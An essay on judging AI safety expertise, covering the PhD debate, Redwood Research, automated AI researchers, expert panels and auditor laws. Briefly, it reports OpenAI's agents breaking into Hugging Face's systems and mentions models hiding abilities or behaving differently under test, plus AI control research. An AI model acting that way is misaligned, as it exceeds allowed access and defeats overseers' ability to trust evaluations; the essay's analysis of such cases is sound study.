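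Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that accuracy feedback on questions about existential risk comes slowly and that good substitutes are hard to find. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for expertise would lead us to expect this problem.

Forecasts matter for some of a research lead's decisions. A lead who expects models to improve slowly may spend three years on a safeguard that the next generation of models can evade. A funder could therefore ask research leads for dated predictions and treat repeated large errors as a mild warning. Rejecting a good engineer over such errors would be less reasonable, because an engineer can secure today's system without knowing what will be possible in 2030.

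Predictions about safety work would be more relevant than predictions of benchmark scores. Researchers could predict whether attackers will break a safeguard before a team tests it, or whether retraining will remove a behaviour that another team has hidden in a model. The results would be known within weeks. An organizer could collect predictions from people with AI doctorates, people with safety experience and people with neither, and compare their accuracy. This would still measure judgement rather than the ability to invent a safeguard.

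### The choice of experts

In the tournament, two analysts decided who counted as an expert by reviewing people's publications and work history. AI Impacts counts anyone who has published at selected conferences. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 survey of 272 people, used a much broader group that included risk managers from banks and other large companies, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, government policymakers and university researchers. The organizers used the Delphi method, in which experts typically answer, see a summary of the group's answers and then have a chance to revise their own.

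Experts in the MIT survey judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organizations took no extra precautions. These figures aren't directly comparable to those from the tournament, where experts gave a 20% chance of catastrophe from all causes by 2100. In the MIT survey, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or a collapse of something like privacy or democratic norms. A single bad hurricane can cause $100 billion in damage. The MIT figures are also averages, which a few very high answers can raise. If nine people say 2% and one says 90%, the average is nearly 11% while the median is 2%.

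The choice of experts can reverse a survey's result even when the questions stay the same. In Field's survey, safety researchers averaged 1.57 on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, and academics averaged 3.27, where 3 is neutral. All respondents averaged 3.13, leaning slightly towards thinking the risks are overstated. A panel with equal numbers of safety researchers and academics would average 2.42 and lean the other way. The safety researchers' average comes from about seven people, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the same reversal can happen in any survey whose groups disagree.

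MIT's broad definition is defensible because the 24 risks range from fraud to weapons, and no one is an expert on all of them. A bank's risk manager probably knows more about fraud than someone who trains language models, but may have no basis for judging whether a model will hide its abilities during a test. Averaging both people's answers on both questions gives each of them as much influence outside their field as within it. An official using the results should look at fraud estimates from people who work on fraud, and at estimates about dangerous capabilities from people who have tested models for them.

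## Career histories and the dispute over the PhD

Anyone who wants to become one of those experts must decide whether to spend about five years on a doctorate first. People in AI safety give conflicting advice, based mostly on their own careers and those of people they know. They usually judge success by whether someone leads a research team or publishes influential work, which is only a rough measure of whether that person has made AI safer.

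### Gleave's case for the PhD

Adam Gleave did a PhD at UC Berkeley and founded FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does alignment research. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Gleave, Ortega and McGowan argue that newcomers to the field undervalue the degree. Ortega and McGowan wrote the first draft from conversations with Gleave, and the opinions are mainly his.

His claim is about research leads. He thinks a PhD is not the best preparation for most roles in AI safety. An engineer will learn faster on a good team, and a doctorate is of limited use in communications or operations. But he thinks a PhD is better than the usual alternatives at teaching people how to come up with research ideas and tell which ones are worth pursuing.

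Gleave's main argument is that a mentor can give feedback faster than experiments can. Testing an idea can take six months, so someone who works alone may test only ten ideas in five years. An experienced mentor can often tell immediately that an idea won't work. A student who proposes one idea a week could receive about 250 such judgements in the same five years, along with the reasons for them. Kahneman and Klein consider this kind of quick, regular feedback necessary for skilled intuition, but here it comes from a person rather than an experiment, so the student may also learn the mentor's mistakes. Gleave suggests learning to predict the judgements of several good researchers, and he expects students to end up disagreeing with their supervisors.

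Independent researchers usually have no such mentor. Research contributors often have one but work on questions that someone else chose. A PhD student gets three to five years of funding, which is enough to try two or more risky lines of research if the supervisor is hands-off.

One reader objected that many doctorates teach bad methods and obscure writing, and sometimes reward fraud, so almost any job would be better preparation than a PhD under a bad supervisor. Gleave agreed that students should avoid such supervisors, but replied that even an ordinary programme teaches some simple habits, such as comparing results with a baseline, repeating runs and reporting confidence intervals. He often finds these missing from AI safety work by people who have had neither a PhD nor close mentoring from an experienced researcher.

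These habits matter when, for example, a researcher retrains a model and it then lies in 24% of 200 test conversations. That result is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the original model's rate of 30%. Even with that baseline, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from about −3 to 15 percentage points, so the retraining may have had no effect. Repeating the training from different random starting points would show whether the result depended on a lucky run.

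Gleave gave no count of how often these things are missing, so this is one experienced reader's impression. The habits also take weeks to learn, so they are a weak reason to spend five years on a degree, and as he worded his claim, close mentoring could substitute for one. He admitted that the admissions process might explain much of why people with PhDs become good researchers, as signalling theory would predict.

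He also describes a more serious limit, which is that a PhD teaches students to predict whether a project will work but does very little to teach them whether the result would matter for safety. He advises students to learn that elsewhere, for instance through safety workshops or an internship with a safety team. He thus concedes much of Yampolskiy's point that expertise in AI is not expertise in AI safety.

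### The case against the PhD

*Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* is by someone who quit a doctorate in technical AI safety in Germany. The writer thinks most academic papers never affect how anyone builds AI, partly because academics can't see which problems companies urgently need to solve. Students may spend years on a problem they have convinced themselves is important. They also can't look inside the most advanced models, and they have much less computing power than a company. But the writer told a reader that this was only a "medium-sized deal" because students can test many ideas on smaller models.

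A PhD takes three to seven years, depending on the country, which is a long time if advanced AI might arrive soon. Students also rely heavily on one supervisor, who may not know their topic well and may reject their best ideas. The writer argues that nobody needs the degree to do research, because machine learning and AI safety are "very non-credentialist" and employers look for evidence of good work.

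The writer recommends a PhD in some circumstances, because it gives people room to develop research taste and a good programme is often easier to get into than a leading company or safety organization. A student who works on safety may also take a place that would otherwise have gone to someone with no interest in safety, whereas a safety organization would have hired another safety researcher. One reader went further and argued that anyone who wants to do research should do a PhD if they can get a place, because it is the easiest way to get funding.

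### Where the two essays disagree

The essays agree on more than their titles suggest. Both say that people learn research taste by trying out their own ideas, and that a bad supervisor can ruin a PhD. Gleave and colleagues even say that working as an engineer at a top safety nonprofit is probably better than doing a PhD at a low-ranked university where nobody works on safety.

Gleave and the writer who quit disagree about feedback partly because they mean different things by it. Gleave means a mentor's opinion of an idea before anyone tests it, while the other writer means finding out whether finished work was useful, which students may learn only long after a project ends. A PhD could easily be better for the first kind and a company for the second, and a research lead in AI safety needs both.

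They also compare the PhD with different alternatives. Gleave mostly compares it with working alone or carrying out other people's ideas, while the writer compares it with a job on a supportive team close to the companies building AI. Those jobs are scarce, as the writer acknowledges, so the case against the PhD is strongest for people who already have a good offer.

The largest disagreement is about how soon transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world profoundly, will arrive. Gleave accepts that a PhD looks unattractive to anyone who expects such AI within five years. He thinks it looks much better with ten years to go, because the graduate would still have about five years as a research lead. A reader pointed out that AI expected "within" ten years might arrive next year. Another replied that research doesn't have to be useful in every possible future, and that a PhD could still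 be worthwhile if it tripled the quality of someone's work.

A simple model can combine these points. Suppose that transformative AI, if it hasn't arrived already, has an even chance of arriving in any period of h years, and that safety research is useful only before it arrives. Someone who starts after a five-year PhD can then expect 2^(−5/h) times as much useful working time as someone who starts now, so the PhD is worthwhile only if it multiplies the value of each later year's work by more than 2^(5/h).

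| Years until an even chance of transformative AI (h) | Improvement needed from a five-year PhD |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5.7 times |
| 3 | 3.2 times |
| 5 | 2 times |
| 10 | 1.4 times |
| 20 | 1.2 times |

The median AGI forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel would put h a little above 20 years. For people who expect AI that can do their own job by 2029, the PhD is worthwhile under the model only if it more than triples the value of their work. The model understates the value of a PhD because it ignores any useful research that students do during it. It also understates the value of starting work now, because people who do so will improve with practice. Nobody has measured how much a PhD improves someone's safety research, so even people who agree on the dates could reasonably choose differently.

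### Careers with and without a doctorate

Opponents of the PhD usually point to interpretability. According to *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, the people who lead this work at Anthropic and Google have no graduate degrees. The writer doesn't name them but presumably means Chris Olah at Anthropic and Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind. Olah did much to make interpretability a field, so it had no established degree when he started.

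Nanda's best-known early paper was about "grokking", in which a network that seems only to have memorized its training examples suddenly learns to solve new ones. He has said he did the core research independently. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, joined afterwards and helped him write it up, which Nanda considered valuable. But Nanda had already had something like an apprenticeship, working on interpretability with Olah at Anthropic.

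Both careers show that people can lead influential safety research without a graduate degree. They are limited evidence against Gleave, because he expects the lack of a mentor to do the least harm in fields with fast experimental feedback, such as interpretability. A theorist working on systems that don't exist yet can't rely on experiments in the same way.

Dan Hendrycks made good use of the freedom that Gleave describes. When he began his PhD at Berkeley, most of the safety community focused on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. He chose to study deep learning more broadly and worked on ways to define and measure reliability. While still a student, he led the creation of MMLU, one of the most widely used tests of what language models know.

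Alex Turner was doing a PhD in AI when he read Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2017 and decided that safety was more important than his topic. After an internship at a Berkeley AI safety research centre, he changed his topic and supervisor. His doctoral research gave a mathematical account of when agents with many different goals would tend to seek power, which made part of the argument for instrumental convergence more precise. His case supports Gleave's point about the value of time for theoretical work, and shows that a student can sometimes leave an unsuitable supervisor.

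Some careers don't fit either side's categories. William Saunders left a machine-learning PhD before writing a thesis and later joined OpenAI's alignment team. Of eleven safety researchers who described their careers to one interviewer, three had dropped out of PhDs, and almost all the others had finished one or were still working on one. A comparison of people with and without doctorates would count Saunders as someone without one, even though he had some of the training. If the early years teach the most, the comparison would understate how much doctoral training helps.

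### Survivorship

Lists of successful people leave out everyone who tried the same route and failed. Someone who spent two years on independent research, ran out of money and went back to ordinary programming is unlikely to appear in an essay about promising careers. The writer who quit a PhD calls independent research "a very risky path" on which most people struggle. The careers of Olah and Nanda therefore show that people can succeed without a graduate degree, but not how often the lack of one holds people back.

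The same problem affects evidence for the PhD. Gleave says that most research leads at AI companies seem to have doctorates. The share of leads with PhDs depends on who tried as well as on who succeeded:

leads with PhDs ÷ leads without = (entrants with PhDs ÷ entrants without) × (success rate with ÷ success rate without)

Suppose three-quarters of leads have PhDs, so that the left side is 3. If a quarter of the people who tried to become leads had PhDs, those with the degree succeeded nine times as often as those without (3 = 1/3 × 9). If nine in ten had PhDs, those with the degree succeeded a third as often (3 = 9 × 1/3). Nobody has published the number of people who tried, so we can't work out from the share of leads with PhDs which case is closer to the truth.

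People hired without a doctorate may be exceptional in some other way, which makes the comparison even harder. A student with ordinary abilities shouldn't assume that skipping the PhD would lead to a career like Olah's. Gleave enjoyed his PhD and the other writer was unhappy, but neither can know how the alternative would have gone, so advice based on their own choices has a similar weakness.

### Redwood Research and its lack of senior researchers

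In 2023 pseudonymous critics argued that Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit founded in 2021, was suffering because it lacked experience in machine learning. Redwood had received about $21 million, roughly a third of it to run a shared office. The critics wrote that its most experienced machine-learning researcher had spent four years at OpenAI, which they considered comparable to having just finished a PhD. The chief technology officer, Buck Shlegeris, had three years' experience as a software engineer and a limited background in machine-learning research. The chief executive, Nate Thomas, had a doctorate in physics, though he had published some machine-learning papers while earning it.

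The critics' main example was Redwood's attempt to build a system that would never continue a text by describing an injury. Redwood used adversarial training, which means finding inputs that fool a model and training it on them. The project fell well short of its goal, and staff still found failures among ordinary random samples. The critics called this "wholly unsurprising", because hundreds or thousands of researchers had spent almost a decade failing to make image classifiers robust, even to changes that people can barely see. They thought a better literature review and some conversations with specialists could have saved considerable time and money.

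Steinhardt, who had advised Redwood, replied that almost any ambitious project that fails will look doomed in hindsight. He thought Redwood had chosen a good problem but had taken several months to abandon methods it could have dropped after one or two. He attributed part of the delay, including a few weeks stuck on what turned out to be a standard problem, to unfamiliarity with earlier research. This is probably the best evidence in the dispute that missing expertise did some harm, because Steinhardt defended the project and had seen the work.

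But Steinhardt rejected the critics' view of Shlegeris. He considered Shlegeris weaker at experiments than most people with machine-learning PhDs but a stronger researcher overall, because he was very good at the conceptual side. Some of the critics then changed their minds about Shlegeris. It was reasonable for them to defer to Steinhardt, since he had watched Shlegeris work and they had judged him by his CV, though Steinhardt's opinion was still only one person's.

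The critics' own comparisons didn't clearly support hiring by credentials either. They judged Redwood's best interpretability paper no more impressive than two others. A pair of PhD students wrote one, and the critics described the other, Nanda's paper on grokking, as mainly the work of two independent researchers. Another commenter thought conventional machine-learning experience could teach bad taste in interpretability, but agreed that Redwood should have hired more people with that experience, especially for adversarial training. That seems right, because adversarial training had a much longer record of failures to learn from than interpretability did.

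Redwood was also young, had grown quickly and had changed direction several times, so we can't tell how much of its trouble came from a lack of senior researchers. Other commenters noted that senior researchers are very scarce in alignment. Redwood had already brought in Steinhardt and others as part-time advisers on later projects, and using advisers this way may be a cheaper way to avoid known dead ends than hiring a senior researcher.

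Later in 2023, Shlegeris and three colleagues published a paper on AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to subvert its developers. The paper became one of Redwood's most influential contributions. Someone judging the team only by its adversarial training project or its shortage of doctorates would probably not have expected that.

### AI agents as safety researchers

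AI agents can now do some of the work that a PhD prepares people for. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten known faults in small language models, such as deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one graphics chip, saw the score and tried again.

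The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. For example, a method that raised a model's honesty rate from 60% to 90% would score 75%, because it gained 30 of the possible 40 percentage points. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of three to five test scores for each fault, so a method that made no improvement on even one test scored zero for that fault. They also disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

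For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people, who had up to eight hours for each idea. They chose these people by experience and publications rather than by degree. All had worked in technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

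The agents had a large advantage because the people never saw a result. An idea that helped on two tests and slightly hurt a third scored zero, even if a small change would have fixed it. The winning method was also the best of roughly 150, and picking the top scorer favours lucky scores. If all 150 were equally good and chance moved their scores by about 3 points, the best would look about 8 points too high. Luck of that size can't explain the gap on deception, but the lack of feedback might explain much of it. On deception, the best human idea and the winning method used the same basic approach of training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure that it gives without it.

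Chen and colleagues also gave agents a human idea as a starting point in 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. This challenges the value of research leads, at least for faults that researchers can already measure. However, both groups had read the same human research, and leaving out the literature review in one run cut the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%. The agents' methods for disguised harmful requests included a technique from a paper Nanda co-authored, and MMLU was one of the three checks on general ability.

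People had also chosen the tests, and the choice mattered a great deal. When agents worked on only one test of whether a model obeys instructions hidden in its data, they closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. The same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one similar test and −11.9% on another, where it made the model worse. An untrained supervisor might easily have taken the 70.9% as proof of success. The paper's title is now more cautious than the original, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

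In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions that had no score to improve. The central questions of two unpublished conference papers were how to control the persona that a language model adopts and how to detect when a model's data have changed. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to work on them, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers graded the results 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

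The agents did all the engineering themselves, except for one software fault that the organizers had to fix. Most of the organizers' collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The agents began with sensible ideas but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other discarded six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then argued that no such method could work. AI reviewers kept rejecting the agents' drafts, often for the reasons the human experts later gave, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again.

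This study is small, and its judges knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also spent months answering the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the organizers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The papers' poor quality still seems clear, and a repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced many of the same failures.

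Both studies used Opus 4.8, so the difference in results probably comes more from the tasks than from the model. The agents did well when somebody had already decided what to measure and poorly when they had to judge whether an idea was finished, promising or hopeless. If that pattern lasts, AI will replace the work of research contributors sooner than the work of research leads, and the skills that Gleave thinks a PhD teaches will become relatively more valuable. But the pattern may not last for the length of a PhD, and Kirgis and colleagues already plan to test newer models.

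Neither study compared people with and without doctorates. A useful experiment would give both groups the same agents and the same open safety question, then have experts grade the results without knowing who produced them.

Agents also weaken the argument that demonstrated work can replace a degree. If an agent can do all the engineering for a project, a candidate's working code no longer shows that the candidate can program. In Spence's model, a signal becomes useless when everyone can obtain it equally easily, and this could happen to some portfolios before it happens to PhDs. An employer could still ask candidates why they chose an experiment, what would have changed their minds and which approaches they abandoned.

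## How employers, governments and expert panels use credentials

An employer with a thousand applicants can't ask all of them which approaches they abandoned, so it has to choose a few, perhaps ten, to interview. Public bodies have the same problem, and must also be able to justify their choices to rejected candidates, politicians and the press.

### Job advertisements and hiring tests

Large AI companies usually consider applicants without doctorates. In its 2025 job advertisements, Anthropic asked for at least a bachelor's degree in a related field or equivalent experience. In its advertisements for safety researchers, OpenAI often mentioned a PhD or another degree in computer science or a similar subject. Google DeepMind has asked research scientists for a PhD in a technical field or equivalent practical experience. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models,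 told technical applicants in 2025 to expect a take-home test and an interview about their answers.

Some employers have described hiring criteria that don't include degrees. 80,000 Hours quotes a hiring manager at Anthropic who would immediately interview anyone able to add a complicated feature to a leading machine-learning library, or fix a serious bug in one, within a few weeks. Doing so is probably less impressive now that coding agents can do much of the work. In 2023, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical research, was open to applicants with no research background. It looked for creativity, experience with algorithms or proofs, broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science, and evidence that the applicant had thought a lot about alignment.

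The guide tells would-be theorists that they are probably suited to the work if they could have got into a top-ten PhD programme in mathematics or theoretical computer science. This treats the PhD much as Spence's model does, because only the ability to get in counts. For machine learning, the guide estimates that applicants to a top-twenty programme need something like a first-author workshop paper and a third-author conference paper, so graduates of those programmes had shown some research ability before they started.

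We also can't learn from advertisements who gets hired, or what those people are then allowed to do. In the early 2020s, one person who knew the laboratories well said that some research engineers at DeepMind had found it difficult to lead projects because of their job title, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had hired people without an undergraduate degree. A DeepMind safety researcher replied that two research engineers in safety were leading projects at the time. He thought that people with PhDs led most projects because they were usually better at leading them, and that he would expect the same pattern if he assigned roles purely on merit.

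Both accounts could be accurate. If a company gives people with PhDs more chances to lead, they will get more practice and may well become better leaders, even if the degree taught them nothing about leading. The dispute is several years old, and DeepMind has since merged with Google's other main AI laboratory. To find out what happens now, we would need to know the degrees of applicants, hires and project leads, which none of these employers appears to publish.

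### The EU and UN panels

The EU's AI Act created a scientific panel to advise the officials who enforce its rules on general-purpose AI. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the panel to 60 people with suitable scientific, technical or sociotechnical expertise. It does not specify a degree and leaves the detailed criteria to a public call for applicants.

The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) sets the minimum at "A PhD in a relevant area OR equivalent experience". Applicants also need professional experience and "proven scientific impact" on AI research or the study of AI's effects. The call doesn't specify what counts as equivalent experience or how to prove impact. A self-taught engineer might have equivalent experience but still struggle to prove scientific impact, because the easiest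 proof is a list of well-cited papers. In practice, someone without a PhD may need a a publication record as a credential instead.

Applicants had to show expertise in at least one of eight areas:

- evaluating models
- assessing risk
- technical safeguards and risk management
- misuse and harms to society
- cyberattacks
- protecting models from theft and leaks
- dangers arising from a model's own tendencies, such as deception
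- measuring the computing power used in training

This definition of an expert is sensible if Kahneman and Klein are right that expertise is usually narrow. The Commission can then match members to tasks, so that a specialist in computing power advises on computing power. But the panel's most serious step, a formal alert that a model may pose a systemic risk, needs a majority of all members. On a full panel, that is 31 people, many of whom may know little about the danger in question and have to rely on colleagues who know more.

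The Commission asked for a letter of up to two pages, a CV, preferably of no more than four pages, and a declaration of interests. Applicants could add a statement from a public authority vouching for their expertise, and the Commission could ask for publications later. It did not ask applicants to assess a model or find flaws in an evaluation.

The European Commission reports that most of the panel's 60 experts, who include Bengio and Gleave, work in academia. This doesn't show how much a PhD helped, because the Commission barred anyone who worked for a provider of AI systems, which excluded many experienced safety researchers. Members are paid only for particular tasks, which is easier to accept for someone with a university salary. Nationality also mattered, because at least four-fifths of the members must come from the EU or three closely associated countries. That leaves at most 12 places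 for people from elsewhere, and 11 of them are filled.

The United Nations set much vaguer criteria. Its General Assembly wanted a panel of 40 people with "outstanding expertise" in AI and related fields, chosen with attention to interdisciplinary perspective and to balance between regions and sexes. A July 2025 draft (United Nations, 2025) already contained the phrase "outstanding expertise", barred UN employees and allowed at most two members with the same affiliation. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) adds that the panel should work with "scientific credibility and rigour". A selector could reasonably interpret "outstanding expertise" to favour a famous professor, a gifted engineer without a degree or a sociologist.

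António Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General* says three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the panel, of whom about one in 65 was chosen. According to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organizations. The Philippine Inquirer describes them as mostly AI experts and quotes an American official who objected to "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen them. The United States had other reasons to oppose the panel, but the complaint is hard to answer when the main criterion is a word like "outstanding". A degree requirement would have excluded good people, but rejected candidates could have checked whether the selectors had followed it.

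### Auditors in Illinois and California

Illinois and California passed three laws in 2026 about the people who audit AI developers, and none mentions a degree. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that only Illinois requires these companies to undergo an independent audit, although California and New York have otherwise similar laws. California's governor signed the other two bills on 9 September, CIO Dive reported. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduce their final texts.

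| Law | Wording on competence | Who must comply | Not yet settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | "demonstrated competence to perform the audit" | The largest developers need a yearly audit from 2028 | What demonstrates competence |
| California AB 1405 | Staff must "collectively possess the knowledge, skills, and abilities necessary to competently perform the audit" | Anyone who audits AI controls required by state law must register from 2029 | Any extra standards the state agency adopts |
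| California SB 813 | "personnel with sufficient technical expertise" | Nobody, because designation as a verifier is voluntary | The criteria, due by 1 January 2028 |

Illinois adds that competence includes experience employing or contracting with people who have "technical expertise in the safety of frontier models". This favours established firms, because a new audit company started by three excellent safety researchers would have the expertise but no experience of employing anyone. The developer also chooses its own auditor and may prefer a lenient one. Illinois limits this temptation by requiring the report to list the people involved and describe their methods, and by making the developer publish a redacted copy.

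An Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has met its legal duties, including following its own published safety plan, and whether its internal controls work. A careful auditor could correctly find that a company had followed its plan even if the plan was bad. Experience in ordinary auditing is useful for this work, but the auditor also needs some knowledge of AI to notice when a company has described a test misleadingly.

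Under AB 1405, auditors who register in California must disclose any relevant certifications they hold, but they don't need to hold any. They must also explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy or validity of their methods, which would be more informative to a customer than most certificates. The state will publish this information along with a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

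California gives special treatment to one credential, the accountancy licence. Licensed accountants count as meeting the state's rules on independence and competence if they follow their profession's standards, and the accountancy board investigates complaints against them. Those standards require professional competence, so an accountant can't lawfully take on an AI audit without the necessary skills. But a licence is good evidence only that someone can examine records and controls, and almost no evidence that they can tell whether a test for deception works. Accountants will probably have to hire AI specialists to assess such tests, and the board may find it hard to judge whether they hired good ones.

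SB 813 lets organizations apply to become official verifiers of AI systems. Applicants must submit their qualifications and their proposed benchmarks and methods, so the agency can judge them on more than their credentials. Developers don't have to use these verifiers, but they have some reason to, because courts can consider an audit when someone sues over harm caused by AI. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version would have led courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person could prove otherwise. Dropping this presumption was wise, because nobody yet knows how to tell a good verifier from a bad one.

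Business groups made a similar point against both bills. Citizen Portal reports that the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because there are no objective standards for judging auditors. BSA, which represents software companies, said the same of SB 813's framework for verifiers. They are right about the lack of standards, but waiting might not produce any. Financial auditors developed many of their standards while doing audits, and the head of a group supporting AB 1405 made the comparison with audited accounts at the hearing. The vague wording could help if it lets the agency change its criteria as methods improve, but it could also let the agency approve almost anyone.

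### Independence is a separate requirement

The texts are generally more precise about conflicts of interest than about skill. Illinois forbids a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bans payment that depends on the result. Under AB 1405, an auditor can't assign anyone who has worked on the audit's subject for the developer in the previous 12 months. The EU bars current employees and contractors of AI providers, and asks applicants to declare relevant jobs and research funding from the past five years.

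Legislators can write precise rules of this kind because a contract or a shareholding is easy to define. The rules make an auditor less likely to hide a problem, but they don't help the auditor find it. They can even reduce the supply of competent auditors, since the people who know a company's models best have often worked there recently. An earlier version of California's AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for a year after the audit, but the final law bars them only from seeking or accepting one during the audit.

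METR's investigation of OpenAI in August 2026 shows the difference between independence and skill. OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR examined how they did it. According to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, METR used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, and its analysis relied on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. The free credits are a reason to question METR's independence but not its skill, and few other organizations could have done the work. Relying on a related model raises a more technical worry, because the model might miss or excuse behaviour that it shares, and only someone who understands such models could judge how serious that is.

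### Professional certificates

An auditor who wants a credential to list on California's registry might take the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional exam, a multiple-choice test run by the International Association of Privacy Professionals. It covers the basics of AI, the laws and standards that apply to it, and how an organization should manage its development and use. Passing shows that someone knows the rules and vocabulary, which is useful for a compliance job, but it doesn't show that they could discover that a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

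The exam for the OffSec Certified Professional, a well-known computer security certificate, is closer to a work test. Candidates get almost 24 hours to break into computers on a practice network, then another day to write a report on how they did it. Passing is decent evidence that someone can find known kinds of weakness in ordinary systems, so a laboratory that needs to secure its test environments could reasonably give the certificate some weight.

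No published study appears to link either certificate to later performance in AI safety. There is more reason to expect the second to predict performance, because it resembles the job and work tests predict performance fairly well in other occupations. But its network contains planted weaknesses, so it can't show how a candidate would handle an AI agent that finds a route nobody planned.

### Occupational licensing

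Research on other licensed occupations may suggest what to expect if governments eventually require a certificate for AI auditors. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) studies American midwives between 1900 and 1940. States and cities began to require licences at different times, so the paper compares changes in maternal deaths in places that had introduced the rule with changes in places that hadn't yet. It estimates that licensing reduced these deaths by roughly 7%. This is unusually good evidence for mandatory credentials because the study measured deaths rather than opinions of the midwives.

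In *Does teacher testing raise teacher quality?*, Angrist and Guryan (2008) compared American states that did and didn't require new teachers to pass a standardized test. States that required the test paid teachers more, as one would expect if it kept some people out, but the study found no evidence that their teachers were better. However, it measured quality by teachers' educational background, which is itself a credential, so it would have missed the benefit of a test that selected excellent teachers from ordinary colleges.

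Licensing can raise the share of competent people in one occupation and lower it in another. Suppose 100 people want to audit AI companies, and 60 of them are competent. If 80% of the competent people and 40% of the others get the licence, there will be 48 competent auditors and 16 incompetent ones. The competent share rises from 60% to 75%, but there are 12 fewer competent auditors, which matters if they are scarce. Now suppose that half of the competent people skip the exam because they have other offers. If the other half all pass, along with 60% of the incompetent people, there will be 30 competent auditors and 24 incompetent ones, and the competent share falls to 56%.

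AI auditing may be closer to the second case. Competent safety researchers have plenty of other work, and a slow or irrelevant exam would put many of them off. Midwifery also had some well-understood precautions, such as keeping hands and instruments clean, so a licence could exclude people who didn't know them. AI safety has a few equivalents, including comparing results with a baseline and reading a sample of transcripts. An exam on these might prevent some bad audits, but it couldn't show that someone can recognize a new danger.

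### Degrees and graded work in official appointments

The case for using degrees to choose people for official roles is mainly practical. A clerk can confirm a doctorate with one email, and a doctorate is now much harder to fake than a portfolio. A minister who appoints a professor can also justify the choice to journalists, even if a candidate with fewer credentials would have been better. Public trust matters for a body like the EU panel because companies will want to dispute its warnings.

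Credential requirements mostly harm the people they screen out, who never appear in the results. A PhD requirement excludes those who couldn't afford the years of study or who live where there are few doctoral programmes, which is a problem for a UN panel that is supposed to represent the world. Established professions may also shape the rules to suit themselves. California's agency has to consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts, and the companies will probably have more staff to send. Finally, a degree doesn't expire, so it doesn't show whether someone who finished a doctorate in machine learning in 2012 has kept up with the field.

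Graded work samples avoid some of these problems but take much longer to assess than CVs. The UN had more than 2,600 candidates. Having two people each spend three hours grading every candidate's sample would have taken 15,600 hours, or about nine years of full-time work. Reading each CV for ten minutes would take about 430 hours. One compromise is to use CVs to pick 200 people and test only those, which would take 1,200 hours of grading, but a good candidate with a weak CV would never get to take the test.

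Selectors could partly fix this by drawing another 50 candidates at random from those they had rejected on their CVs. Grading them would take 300 more hours. If the graders didn't know which group each candidate came from, the selectors would learn how often they had misjudged candidates by their CVs.

California has until January 2028 to define "sufficient technical expertise", and it could test would-be verifiers in a similar way. The agency could give each applicant 20 models, ten of which have a harmful behaviour that another team has trained into them and hidden. The other ten would be harmless, so that an applicant couldn't get full marks by calling every model dangerous. The test would still be rough, because if an applicant found eight of the ten hidden behaviours, the 95% interval for the true success rate would run from about 44% to 97%. The agency would need more models, or repeated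 tests over several years, to separate good verifiers from average ones, and it would have to keep inventing new behaviours as applicants learned the old ones.
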